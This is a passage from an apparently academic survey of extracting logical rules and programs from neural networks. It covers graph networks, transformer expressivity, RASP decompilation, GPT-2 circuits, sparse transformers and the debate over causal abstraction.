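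Morris and colleagues also give a test for "unbounded" channels, which have no sound rules. One example is a channel that is on when a node has more blue neighbours than green ones. If a rule correctly predicts that the channel is on in some dataset, adding enough green neighbours will turn the channel off. The rule will still apply, because Datalog without negation cannot exclude the added nodes, so its prediction will be wrong for the enlarged dataset. K# can describe the same channel with one short inequality, so a channel with no sound Datalog rule may still have a simple description in another language.

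They trained R-GCNs on standard benchmarks for completing knowledge graphs and on data from LogInfer, a framework that tests networks on known rules. Many of the networks reached high or nearly perfect accuracy. But every channel of every network trained in the ordinary way was unbounded, so no Datalog rule was sound for these networks. This was true even when the rules behind the LogInfer data were monotonic, although a network that had learned those rules exactly would have satisfied them in every dataset.

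A rule may still hold on all realistic data, since the graph that refutes it might need far more facts about one node than any real knowledge graph contains. But Morris and colleagues think the result raises concerns about how well R-GCNs generalise and whether anyone can explain their predictions. Their analysis doesn't cover versions of R-GCN that divide a sum by the number of neighbours.

They then changed the training in two ways, both of which repeatedly set weights to zero if their magnitude was below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off made more channels behave monotonically and more sound rules extractable, but it also made the networks less accurate.

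## Transformers, from small exact cases to large language models

In a graph neural network, the edges of the graph determine which nodes exchange information. A transformer computes this from the input. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. In each layer, an attention head compares the list at one position with the lists at the positions available to it, and gives each of these a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With two positions, for example, scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The head uses these weights to average information from the lists and adds the result to the list at the original position. A small feedforward network then updates each list separately. Most language models also use masking, which makes only the position itself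 and earlier positions available.

### Hard attention and temporal logic

The cleanest result is for transformers with hard attention, in which each head reads only the highest-scoring position and breaks ties by taking the leftmost or rightmost one. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proves that such transformers are equivalent to linear temporal logic (LTL) when they use strict masking, which prevents a position from attending to itself, and have no position embeddings, the extra numbers that encode each token's position.

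LTL treats the positions in a sequence as moments in time. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has the operators "since" and "until". The formula "φ since ψ" is true at a position if ψ held at some earlier position and φ has held everywhere in between. One of the paper's examples is

# ∧ (b since #),

which is true at the end of a sequence if the last symbol is # and nothing but b's separates it from an earlier #. The sequence a#bb# satisfies the formula and #ba# does not. A hard-attention head can check this in one step. The last position attends to the most recent earlier symbol that isn't a b, and the formula is true if both that symbol and the last one are #.

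The sets of sequences that LTL can define are the star-free languages, and first-order logic with an ordering of positions defines the same sets. The sequences ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free language because they can be described without counting, as the sequences of a's and b's that start with a, end with b, and never contain aa or bb. Parity isn't star-free, so no transformer of this kind can compute it, although the recurrent network above did so with only one hidden number. With position embeddings that repeat at regular intervals, a transformer can tell whether a row of a's has even length, but it still can't compute parity.

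Yang and colleagues translate a network into a formula by using the fact that its activations can take only finitely many values. With two input symbols, there are initially two possible lists of numbers. A head adds to each list either nothing or something it copies from one other position, so there are at most 2 × 3 = 6 possible lists after one layer, 6 × 7 = 42 after two and 1,806 after three. These limits don't depend on the length of the input, so a program can record everything the network computes with a fixed number of true-or-false entries per position. Yang and colleagues write such programs in a small language called B-RASP and then translate them into LTL. For any network in the class, the resulting formula is a sound and complete description of which sequences the network accepts, but it may be very long because one step of the translation can make the program exponentially larger.

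Another of their B-RASP programs checks brackets nested at most two deep. It first compares each position with its immediate neighbours and marks every "(" directly followed by a ")", along with that ")". For each remaining bracket, it then searches for the nearest unmarked bracket on the side where the partner should be. In (()()), the first step marks the two inner pairs, and the second matches the outer brackets.

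### Soft attention with rounded numbers

Actual transformers use softmax attention, which spreads over many positions. Li and Cotterell (*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, 2025) found the matching logic for soft attention when all numbers have a fixed precision, as on a computer. They kept strict masking and again left out position embeddings. The logic is a small part of LTL whose only temporal operator is "at some earlier position".

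The restriction is severe. Hard attention can pick out the most recent match because it breaks ties by position, while a soft head gives equal weight to positions with equal contents. Li and Cotterell also show that these transformers recognise exactly the languages of automata that never return to a state they have left. Such an automaton can check that an a, a b and a c occur in this order, because it only has to move forward, but it can't check that brackets match, even when they nest only two deep, because each closing bracket would take it back to an earlier state.

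Li and Cotterell then trained transformers on languages within the logic and languages outside it. The networks were always right on sequences longer than those in the training data when the language was within the logic, but they made mistakes when it was outside, whatever the learning rate and random seed.

Two papers extend this kind of result. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) gives exact logics for attention heads that attend only to the last few positions, and for mixtures of these with ordinary heads. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) covers the architecture with separate networks for reading input and writing output. Its construction depends on underflow, the rounding of very small numbers to zero. The logic that fits a transformer can therefore depend on details of computer arithmetic that would not usually be considered part of what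 the network has learned.

### Majority quantifiers and a one-sided theorem

With fixed precision, a head can't average over an arbitrarily long text, because the weights eventually round to zero. In practice this hardly matters. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, calculate that ordinary 16-bit numbers allow uniform attention over about 10⁸ tokens. They therefore let the precision grow with the logarithm of the input's length, and prove that first-order logic with majority quantifiers can express every transformer of this kind. A majority quantifier is true if a condition holds for at least half of all positions. The logic can define the sequences that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, for instance, with three conditions:

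- at least half of the symbols are a,
- at least half of the symbols are b,
- no b comes before an a.

No finite automaton can recognise this language.

D'Avila Garcez and Odense mistakenly list transformers and first-order logic with majority as equivalent, citing this theorem. Merrill and Sabharwal state in a footnote that the theorem holds in only one direction, that they believe many sentences of the logic have no matching transformer, and that an exact characterisation remains open. Their abstract is easy to misread because it describes transformers as "equivalently expressed" in the logic, which means that each transformer has an equivalent sentence, not that the two classes are equivalent.

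For extraction, the direction they did prove is enough, because it gives every such transformer a formula that completely describes its inputs and outputs.

An equivalence does hold under further conditions. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, add blank tokens to the input and use heads that average over all positions tied for the highest score. If a formula has k variables and the text has n tokens, there are nᵏ ways to assign positions to the variables, and the transformer uses one blank token as storage for evaluating the formula under each assignment. With as many blanks as needed, these transformers match first-order logic with a majority quantifier over pairs of positions. The construction is inefficient, since a formula with three variables and a text of 1,000 tokens would need a billion blanks.

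| Transformer | Logic | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, strict masking, no position embeddings | LTL | equivalence |
| Soft attention, fixed precision, strict masking, no position embeddings | LTL with only "earlier" | equivalence |
| Precision that grows with the logarithm of the length | First-order logic with majority | upper bound |
| Averaging over ties, with blank tokens | First-order logic with paired majority | equivalence |

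Deployed language models differ from all four. They use soft attention with masks that let a position attend to itself, and they encode positions in some way. When the hard-attention transformers of Yang and colleagues use such masks instead of strict ones, they can't tell a symbol from the same symbol repeated, so they can no longer recognise abab. Probably the largest difference is that a language model generates its answer token by token and takes its earlier output as input. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their proof fails once a transformer can add tokens to its own input. Most of the logical results also concern a single yes-or-no answer, while a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

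### Programs that compile into transformers

A formula with one entry for each activation is hard to read, so other researchers have turned to programs. In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted automata from recurrent networks, designed a programming language called RASP whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), RASP has two main kinds of variable. One holds a value for each position in the sequence. The other, called a selector, determines which positions read from which, as an attention pattern does in a transformer.

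Lindner and colleagues wrote Tracr, a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. This is model building in practice, but it starts from a program instead of a set of logical constraints. Compiled transformers are useful for testing interpretability methods because the right answer is known in advance, and two collections contain 121 and 86 programs for this purpose. But these networks are unusual in that they have only hard attention and often have more layers than the program needs. Several groups have trained decompilers that recover the program from a Tracr network, which shows that the compiler can be undone but not that a trained network contains a program.

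Another option is to train a transformer under constraints that make it easy to read. *Weights to Code* trains networks in which each attention head learns to copy a single number from a single position, and each feedforward unit reads only two numbers. After training, it identifies what each head copies, for example "the previous number" or "the largest of the last few", and searches for a short formula for each unit. One network was trained to detect whether exactly one of the last two bits was 1, and the code extracted from it simplifies to x + y − 2xy, where x and y are the two bits.

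They tested the method on 24 tasks with whole-number outputs, most of them from the benchmark for MIPS, the system that turns recurrent networks into Python. The extracted programs were fully correct on 20 tasks, while those from MIPS were fully correct on 21. The failures included dividing by three, with 67 per cent accuracy, and simulating a magnetic field, with 2 per cent. The researchers left out tasks whose rules the formula search can't express, so the success rate applies to tasks chosen to suit the method. Unlike MIPS, the method also handles quantities that vary continuously, such as the height of a falling object.

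The constraints also affect which program the network learns. To find the larger of two successive numbers, the network normally used a formula, but without any feedforward units it learned to copy the larger number directly.

### Decompiling ordinary transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs from transformers trained in the standard way. They use their own dialect of RASP, which has soft attention, and work in two steps.

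The first step rewrites the whole transformer as a program. Each variable stands for one path along which information about tokens or positions can travel through the heads. The translation is exact if a linear operation can replace layer normalisation, which rescales the activations. At this stage the program completely describes how the network maps inputs to outputs, but its size grows exponentially with the number of layers. The program for a network with four layers of four heads, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, had 16,201,616 lines.

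The second step removes every part of the program that makes little difference to the output, and tries to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "the position before this one". The program for finding the most frequent character shrank to three lines. It averages over all the tokens to get the share of each character, and outputs the character with the largest share. The program from a one-layer network for the same task also shrank to three lines, from 56.

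The program for copying a string is just as easy to follow. At each position it records the preceding token. To continue the copy after writing c, it finds the position in the original where the preceding token is c and writes the token at that position. This works only if no token occurs twice, which was true of every string the network was trained on. In "cact", both a and t follow a c, so the rule doesn't determine which to write.

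Huang and colleagues trained their networks on sequences of fewer than 50 symbols and then tested them on lengths up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program and the network gave the same answer at every relevant position for at least 90 per cent of random inputs. The results depended heavily on whether the network had coped with the longer sequences:

| | Tasks | Decompiled |
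|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, network generalised to longer inputs | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic tasks, network did not | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, network generalised to longer inputs | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages, network did not | 3 | 0 |

They regard the failures on networks that didn't generalise as a finding about transformers, not a weakness of the method, since a network that relies on many special cases has no short program to find. This is plausible, and it fits an earlier conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when the task has a short RASP program. But the five failures in the third row show that a failed extraction isn't by itself evidence that a network relies on many special cases. One of the five was the network for brackets nested at most three deep, where linear normalisation didn't work, although the method extracted programs from the networks for depths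 two, four and twelve.

The program for depth four averages over the sequence instead of storing a count of brackets. This gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and a marker that occurs once, at the start. Another opening bracket is allowed if the share of opening brackets exceeds that of closing brackets by less than four times the marker's share. The comparison stays correct as the sequence gets longer because the contribution of each bracket shrinks in proportion to the marker's share.

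By Li and Cotterell's theorem, a fixed-precision transformer of the kind they study can't do this for sequences of every length. There is no contradiction, because the averages lose their accuracy only on sequences far longer than 150 symbols. But the extracted program describes the network only on the lengths tested, because the network's arithmetic isn't precise enough to do this at every length.

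The 90 per cent threshold also means that the short program may disagree with the network on up to one random input in ten. Only the first, unreadable program is exact. In the task of finding the most frequent character, an error of that size would be harmless to someone who wants to know the general method, but they would still not know what the network does when two characters are nearly tied.

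Huang and colleagues haven't applied the method to large language models. They think that a whole language model is unlikely to be equivalent to a simple program, because its training data contain so much grammar and factual knowledge, but that parts of one could be. The search-and-copy step in the copying program, known as an induction head, occurs in real language models.

### A circuit in GPT-2 and the test for completeness

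For language models, researchers usually settle for a circuit, a part of the network that is responsible for one behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 144 attention heads, uses to finish a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". They found 26 heads that carry out three steps:

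1. Some heads notice that "John" occurs twice.
2. Others pass this on and keep attention away from "John".
3. The remaining name gets most of the attention, and a last group of heads copies it to the output.

To test the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar of the sentence but removes the information about which name is repeated. They judged the circuit by three criteria. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model, minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant, and complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task.

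A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons that both copy input a, and its output is on if either neuron is on. A circuit with only one of these neurons behaves exactly like the network, so it is faithful, but it leaves out half of the mechanism. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a completeness test that compares the circuit with the full model after some of the circuit's components are switched off in both. In this example, switching off the circuit's neuron makes the circuit fail, while the full network still works because it has the other neuron.

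GPT-2 has such spare parts. When Wang and colleagues switched off the heads that copy the name, other heads that don't normally copy it took over. These backup heads are among the 26, but finding them required damaging the model, and nobody can be sure of having tried the right kind of damage. Even 26 heads can be switched off in about 67 million combinations. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests", though it does much better than a simpler circuit that is also faithful.

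Completeness in this sense is much weaker than extraction completeness. It concerns one task, and Wang and colleagues generated all their sentences from 15 templates. They measured success by how much more probable the model makes the right name than the other name. GPT-2 makes the right name more probable in 99.3 per cent of cases, but gives it an average probability of only 49 per cent, and the circuit isn't meant to explain where the rest goes. The circuit also covers only attention heads. It contains 1.1 per cent of them, counting each head separately at each position, but all the feedforward networks keep running. Switching off all of these networks except the first makes the model unable to do the task, so the circuit leaves part of the mechanism unexplained.

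A circuit found on one kind of sentence may also fail on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests this on GPT-2 with variants that, for example, reorder the names or add a third person. An automatic method chose the circuits, each limited to 5 per cent of the model's connections. Their faithfulness scores ranged from −0.85 to 0.42. Even on the kind of sentence used to find each circuit, the best score was 0.40, so the change of sentence can't be the only problem. The circuits may have been too small, or the method may have picked the wrong connections. These scores don't apply to the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues analysed by hand, but they are a reason not to call any one subgraph "the" circuit for a task.

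### Attribution graphs and their error terms

Heads and neurons are often poor units for an explanation, because a single neuron can respond to many unrelated things. A newer approach trains an auxiliary network to re-express the model's activations as features, each active on only a few inputs and ideally corresponding to one concept. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use such features to build an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the active features influence each other and the output on one prompt.

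The features never reproduce the activations perfectly, so the graph needs error terms for the difference. If an activation is 10 and the features account for 8, an error term of 2 makes up the rest. The total is then correct, but the 2 is unexplained. The smaller the error terms on the paths that matter, the more the graph explains. Each graph covers only one prompt, so even a graph without error terms wouldn't show how the model handles another prompt.

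In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) also object that methods of this kind get readable circuits by treating complicated, incompletely understood computations as single steps. The circuit may therefore reflect the chosen features as well as the model, and different features could give a different explanation.

### Transformers trained with few connections

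Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoid the auxiliary network by training transformers that are simpler from the start. The models learn to predict Python code. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has just a few connections.

For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right kind of quotation mark to end a string, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performs the task well when all other neurons are fixed at their average activation. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predict code equally well. Switching off only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

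The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects that a string has opened, and another has a positive value for a double quotation mark and a negative value for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. This explanation covers the whole mechanism and accounts for every weight in the circuit. However, the circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation doesn't cover the purposes of the 32 that are outside the circuit. Only some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data.

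A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues reasoned that this should fail on long lists, because the same two brackets make up a smaller share of a longer text. The full model did make this mistake, as did ordinary transformers of similar ability. The depth-four program avoids it by comparing its averages with the share of the start marker, which shrinks at the same rate.

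This prediction is better evidence for the explanation than agreement on test examples would be, because it concerns inputs that nobody had used to find the circuit. The circuit and the model both fail on these inputs, which also answers a doubt about the method. The search rewards circuits for giving correct answers, not for agreeing with the model, so it could in principle produce a circuit that is right where the model is wrong.

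Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand the three circuits that looked simplest, and each took about a day. They haven't managed to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also expect that sparse models will never match the most capable systems, because sparse models are so inefficient to train and run. To get around this, they train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer, so that the sparse model can serve as a readable stand-in. They call these results preliminary, and any explanation obtained this way can be no more accurate than the translation.

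*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that one can individually explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers, but that this isn't true of ordinary ones such as Pythia-70m, a small language model used for comparison. Only the share of nonzero weights explained measures progress, because if 999 out of 1,000 weights are zero, one can "explain" 99.9 per cent of them by saying that they do nothing. An explanation that fits a weight on one kind of text may not fit it on another, because the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

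## Which reading of a network's states is the right one

A rule extracted from a network is about penguins or brackets only because somebody has decided which activation patterns stand for them. This was done by labelling each neuron in the penguin network, and by dividing the values of h into "even" and "odd" in the parity network. *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2025; first version 2022) explicitly includes this decision in its definition of what it means for a network to encode a set of statements.

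### Three choices behind every encoding

The encoding map assigns a set of interpretations to each state of the network, because a state may not fix the truth value of every atom. If a network has neurons only for the atoms A and B, the state (0,1) stands for every interpretation in which A is false and B is true, whatever the value of a third atom C.

Next, one needs the states that the network settles in or keeps returning to. For a feedforward network, these are the pairs of inputs and outputs. Finally, an aggregation function combines the sets belonging to these states into a single set, M_N, usually by union or intersection.

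Let L be a set of statements and M_L the set of its models. The framework then defines three relations:

- A network is a neural model of L if M_N is not empty and lies inside M_L.
- It is a semantic encoding of L if, in addition, L entails another set of statements L′ exactly when M_N lies inside the set of models of L′.
- A class of networks and a logic are semantically equivalent if every set of statements in the logic has a semantic encoding in the class, and every network in the class is a semantic encoding of some set.

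If a network is a neural model of L, then L is a sound extraction from it, and if the network is a semantic encoding of L, the extraction is also complete. Semantic equivalence is a form of expressive equivalence. All three depend on the chosen map and aggregation.

One of their examples has two neurons, A and B. Each has a bias of 2, a connection of weight −1 to itself and a connection of weight −1.5 to the other. A neuron is on at the next step if its total input is at least 0.

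| State (A, B) | Input to A | Input to B | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 2 | 2 | (1,1) |
| (0,1) | 0.5 | 1 | (1,1) |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0.5 | (1,1) |
| (1,1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | (0,0) |

From any initial state, the network ends up alternating between (0,0) and (1,1). Under union, M_N contains the interpretations where A and B are both false and those where both are true, so the network encodes "A if and only if B". It is also a neural model of A → B, but not a semantic encoding of it, because B → A is true of the network and doesn't follow from A → B. Under intersection, M_N is empty because no interpretation makes A both true and false, so the same states amount to a contradiction.

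Union suits this network because each state describes a complete alternative, whereas intersection is right when each state describes only part of a situation. In another of their examples, two neurons encode one of four objects, with (1,1) for a, (1,0) for b, (0,1) for c and (0,0) for d. Two more give the truth values of properties R₁ and R₂ for that object, and both are on if at least one of the first two is on, and off otherwise. Each stable state describes one object. The intersection of all four leaves one interpretation, in which both properties are true of a, b and c and false of d. Union would admit every interpretation that is right about at least one object.

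### Hopfield networks and local minima

For Hopfield networks and penalty logic, the natural map has one atom per neuron, but one still has to choose which states to count. Suppose the sentences are A ↔ B with weight 2 and A with weight 1. The penalty, which again matches the network's energy, is

1 + A + 2B − 4AB,

which is 0 if both atoms are true, 1 if both are false, 2 if only A is true and 3 if only B is true. Penalty logic selects the interpretation where both are true. But a network that starts with both neurons off stays there, because switching on either one alone would raise the energy.

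This network encodes A ↔ B under union if every stable state counts, as in the framework, but A ∧ B if only the lowest-energy state counts. Only the second reading, which ignores the local minimum, agrees with penalty logic.

### The wall that runs Wordstar

The definitions place no limit on the encoding map, so a network with a single stable state can encode any consistent set of statements L. If the map assigns all the models of L to the stable state, then M_N equals M_L and the network is a semantic encoding of L, whatever the map assigns to the other states. Depending on the map, the same network encodes "penguins fly", "penguins don't fly" or the rules of chess.

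d'Avila Garcez and Odense compare this with an objection to the theory that thinking is a kind of computation. The philosopher John Searle said that the wall behind him implements Wordstar, an early word processor, because one can match the wall's physical states to the steps of the program. A large enough wall would implement any program whatsoever. If so, the claim that a brain implements some computation does not distinguish it from a wall. Hilary Putnam had made a similar argument about automata.

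The parity automaton shows how the trick works. As it reads 1, 1, 0, 1, it goes through the states even, odd, even, even, odd. Meanwhile, a wall passes through five slightly different physical states, w₀ to w₄. If we call w₀, w₂ and w₃ "even" and w₁ and w₄ "odd", the wall has gone through the same sequence. But whoever assigned these labels had to work out the parity first, so the wall contributed nothing to the computation.

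The objection also applies to completeness proofs. A proof that L completely describes a network under some map is worthless, because such a map exists for almost any L.

### Which maps to allow

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as those that give each atom its own neuron. Such a map cannot encode the models of L by itself, so the network must encode them. Odense and d'Avila Garcez also suggest requiring the map to be continuous, so that a small change in the state makes only a small change in the interpretation. But using one neuron per atom excludes concepts spread over many neurons, and it cannot handle statements about infinitely many objects.

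Even the simplest maps leave some ambiguity. d'Avila Garcez and Odense mention a small network from the literature that computes either "and" or "or", depending on how one groups its states. A single neuron can illustrate this. Let it have two inputs with weights of 1 and a threshold of 2. If 1 means true, its output is true when both inputs are true. If 0 means true, its output is true when at least one input is true. The formal definition of a one-neuron-per-atom map permits both conventions. (The at-least-two neuron with three inputs happens to have the same description under both.)

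A better reply is that the map must preserve causal structure, meaning the way the parts affect one another, including in cases that did not occur. This requirement excludes the wall, because its list doesn't determine what would have happened if the third symbol had been 1. The intervals for the parity network do determine this, since a 1 always moves h from one interval to the other. However, later results show that the requirement fails to exclude some sufficiently complicated maps.

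Other philosophers require the states to carry information about the outside world, or the computation to benefit the organism. d'Avila Garcez and Odense propose a counterpart for networks, in which an encoding is relevant if it bears on how well the network can learn its dataset. Many recent methods tie the logic directly to the data. In a network that compares two images of digits, the atom "x is smaller than y" has the images themselves as its arguments, and the output neuron gives its truth value. This leaves little freedom in interpreting the inputs and outputs, but it doesn't help with hidden neurons, because the framework requires two states that differ only in their hidden neurons to have the same interpretations. d'Avila Garcez and Odense acknowledge that nobody has yet found general conditions for a relevant map.

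### Testing a reading by intervention

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have developed the causal reply into a theory for interpreting hidden neurons, called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for the field and a safeguard against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

The test starts with a hypothesis about the network's algorithm. Suppose a network receives four items and must answer "yes" if the first pair and the last pair both match, or if neither does. It might compute whether each pair matches and then compare the two results. To test whether a group of neurons represents "the first pair matches", researchers can run the network on one input where that pair matches and another where it doesn't, then repeat the first run with the group's activations copied in from the second. If the hypothesis is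 right, the answer should flip.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such exchanges in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a popular method, distributed alignment search, as a search for linear subspaces that can be spread over many neurons, so a variable doesn't need neurons of its own. The method learns a rotation of the activation space after which a few coordinates represent the variable.

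### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether tests like these single out one explanation. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is on. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit.

They first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85 such circuits. For each circuit, they searched for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate that fits the gates before it. They found 45,543 readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

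A network can have more than one reading because a neuron's activations can be divided into "on" and "off" at different points. A neuron that adds two binary inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. A cut between 0 and 1 makes it an "or" gate, and a cut between 1 and 2 makes it an "and" gate. Later neurons can sometimes rule out one of these readings. The parity network combines such a neuron with a second one that is on only when both inputs are on. No gate could compute XOR from two "and" neurons, so the first must be read as "or". But if the network also has a copy of the first neuron, and the two share its outgoing weight, only one of them has to be read as "or", and the other can be read as either gate.

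Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that match the algorithms' steps under interventions. They found 159 ways to map the algorithms onto the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. So the causal test also couldn't determine which algorithm the network uses or where.

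The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. These counts are too low, because the search skipped the densest circuits and any reading that spreads a gate over several neurons.

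The totals include differences that few people would care about. Two circuits that differ by one unnecessary connection count as separate explanations, as do two copies of the same algorithm in different parts of the network. XOR also has only four input patterns, so an explanation can be checked against only a few cases. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four gates.

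Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone. Each works with the unaltered earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many circuits.

They discuss whether an explanation of a network needs to be unique. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. An explanation that predicts a network's behaviour and helps people control it may likewise be enough. Picking the smallest circuit isn't a reliable way to get a single explanation. In their experiments, more than one explanation remained after selecting for simplicity, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

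### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a counterpart of the Wordstar objection for causal abstraction. If the map between activations and variables can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, with perfect accuracy under the kind of exchange described above.

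The theorem makes five assumptions. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all texts can. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer. Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to fit the algorithm's steps. Finally, the network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

Under these assumptions, a map can carry out the algorithm itself. Since no two inputs share an activation pattern, the map can recover the input from the pattern, calculate the variable and store it in the coordinates reserved for it. After an exchange, the map only has to output a pattern that makes the rest of the network produce the required answer. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

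The assumption that different inputs produce different activations excludes some of the networks in the earlier cases. The parity network keeps only a single 0 or 1, so no map can recover from it how many 1s the sequence contained. A network that discards information is therefore harder to misread. Transformers may discard very little. Sutter and colleagues prove that, with exact arithmetic, a transformer with random initial weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations.

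An existence proof doesn't show that anyone would find such a map in practice, so the researchers looked for one in small networks trained on the matching-pairs task. They compared three kinds of map: one that uses the neurons as they are, a linear one, and a non-linear one that is itself a neural network. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables are no longer there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached over 80 per cent accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

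Every map failed for one algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent. Sutter and colleagues think the non-linear map was too small, since the first item seems recoverable from the activations.

They also tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the task from the GPT-2 circuit, which is to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. The algorithm has one variable, for the order of the names. A non-linear map aligned it perfectly with untrained models of every size. The trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters can't do the task, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them, though less accurately than before training.

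The maps passed tests on new sentences, but their accuracy was low when the sentences contained names that were not in the maps' training data. The maps had apparently memorised the names, and an ordinary test set was not enough to reveal this. Testing on new kinds of input is a useful safeguard, although a map that passes could still fail on other kinds.

Another option is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy rose during training along with the model's own performance, as one would expect if the map reflected something real in the model. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the map may have learned part of the task. And if a model stores some information non-linearly, a linear map will miss it, while an unrestricted map may find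 structure the model doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

### Attempts to restrict the map in 2026

*Parasite Features* (2026) weakens the case for linear maps. It gives conditions under which these maps find "parasite" features, which link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the hypothesised variable. In one experiment, a more flexible kind of linear map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Finding a parasite doesn't prove that the real feature is absent, since the model may represent it non-linearly. So the paper still recommends trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail, using tasks hard enough to expose a false match.

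There was an earlier dispute about a similar problem. According to Méloux and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions can misrepresent a network's mechanism by activating dormant pathways, which the network doesn't normally use. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation can still be used to predict and control the network's behaviour. Both can be right, because an intervention can control behaviour through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

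*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) doesn't require the analyst to choose a map. It simplifies a network by replacing some of its mechanisms and uses the remaining activations as they are, so a good score can't come from a learned map. The drawback is that the parts of the resulting smaller network still need names. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes the limiting case, in which every circuit is an interpretation of itself, "albeit this is not very useful".

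### Which earlier cases fix the reading in advance

Many of the earlier methods avoid the problem because the task itself supplies the atoms:

| Case | What fixes the reading | What someone still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults and Hebbian learning | A given list of neurons for each concept | In a trained network, the list itself |
| If-then rules | Input features and output classes | Nothing, unless the rules mention hidden neurons |
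| ReLU networks | Inputs, as degrees of truth | Nothing |
| Automata | Input symbols and the final answer | Nothing for the answers; regions for the hidden states |
| Programs from recurrent networks | Input and output values | The bits or integers in the hidden states |
| Graph networks | Colours or facts at each node | Nothing |
| Transformers as formulas | Input symbols and the final answer | Nothing |
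| Circuits in language models | Tokens | The relevant parts and what each represents |

The exact translations all apply to cases where the inputs already have a meaning and the rest can be calculated from them, including what the hidden neurons compute. In a ReLU network, each hidden neuron gets a formula in the inputs, and any two correct formulas for the same neuron are equivalent, so Searle's trick of choosing an interpretation to fit the states doesn't work.

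When researchers have to search for a reading, how much a mistake matters depends on how they use the reading. Weiss and colleagues divide a recurrent network's hidden states into regions only to look for counterexamples, so a bad division can make them miss one but doesn't change what "accept" means. MIPS, which turns recurrent networks into Python, needs a correct reading of the hidden states to get its formulas, but researchers can test the finished program against known outputs.

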